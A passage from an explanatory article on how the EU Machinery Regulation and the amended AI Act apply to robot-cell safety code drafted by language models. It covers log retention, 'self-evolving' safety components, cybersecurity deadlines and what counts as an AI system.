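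Existing logs may need extra work to meet this requirement. Siemens' change history is optional and starts over after 5,000 entries. If an agent compiles the safety program 100 times a day and each compilation creates one entry, the history is full after 50 days. The company should archive each history before it starts over, along with every version loaded into the controller. It should also record which model produced a draft and who approved it, which would help explain a mistake later.

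The third group covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery in which such systems perform safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes this wording from the Regulation. Both need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that an EU country has authorized for this work. The machine must also stay within defined limits however its behavior develops.

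Fixed muting logic does not evolve, so a language model's involvement in drafting it should not trigger this assessment. Other cases are less clear:

| What runs in the robot cell | Does the "self-evolving" rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Accepted ladder code that a model drafted | Probably not |
| A camera system that learned in the factory of its maker and no longer changes | Disputed |
| A camera system that keeps learning while the cell operates | Yes, if it performs a safety function |
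| An agent that keeps rewriting the muting logic during production | Possibly |

In the second row, the dispute is whether "self-evolving" includes a model that has finished learning. Gowling WLG reads the term broadly and expects mandatory certification for any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. Industry groups complained that the meaning had not been settled. In the last row, each version of the code is fixed, but the system as a whole changes its own behavior. A company that gives an agent this much freedom can no longer rely on the argument that the AI only helped with development.

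Industry groups have also asked for more time to meet the cybersecurity provisions. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) proposes a delay until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, applies in full. The groups put the cost at more than one million euros per platform architecture, but this figure comes from companies that want a delay. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the postponement, arguing that companies had long known about the dangers of remote access.

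At the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* in April 2026, the European Commission said it foresaw no delay. EN 50742, the standard that should help manufacturers meet the requirements, was due in October 2026, only about three months before the requirements apply. Until manufacturers can apply a suitable harmonized standard in full, some may need a notified body for the cybersecurity part of the assessment.

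### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that serve as safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of these requirements for machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

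| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment moves machinery out of the main high-risk rules of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the rules on corruption, logs and self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules of the AI Act for certain uses of AI, such as biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules of the AI Act for other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

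The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". A component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates work does not perform a safety function under this definition. However, a component also counts if its failure endangers people, so an AI assistant can still be a safety component.

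A code generator on an engineer's computer is not a component of the robot cell, and the ladder code it wrote is probably not an AI system. The AI Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer outputs from its inputs, while the muting block only executes fixed logic. One could object that the Act's introduction excludes only software whose rules come solely from people, and a model wrote these rules, but the code would still have to meet the definition. The camera that recognizes people is different because it performs a safety function and makes inferences while it runs.

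Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticizes the amendment for leaving a "two-year limbo" in which machinery has no equivalent AI-specific rules on matters such as data quality. The criticism is fair for a camera system. However, the original high-risk rules for such products would not have applied until August 2027, so the amendment delays them by about a year. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving safety components start in January 2027.

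The gap matters much less for AI-drafted ladder code because neither the old high-risk rules nor the planned requirements are aimed at fixed code in a safety PLC. If the muting limit is missing, the machine fails the ordinary requirements for a safe control system, and the manufacturer is responsible whether an engineer or a language model left the limit out.
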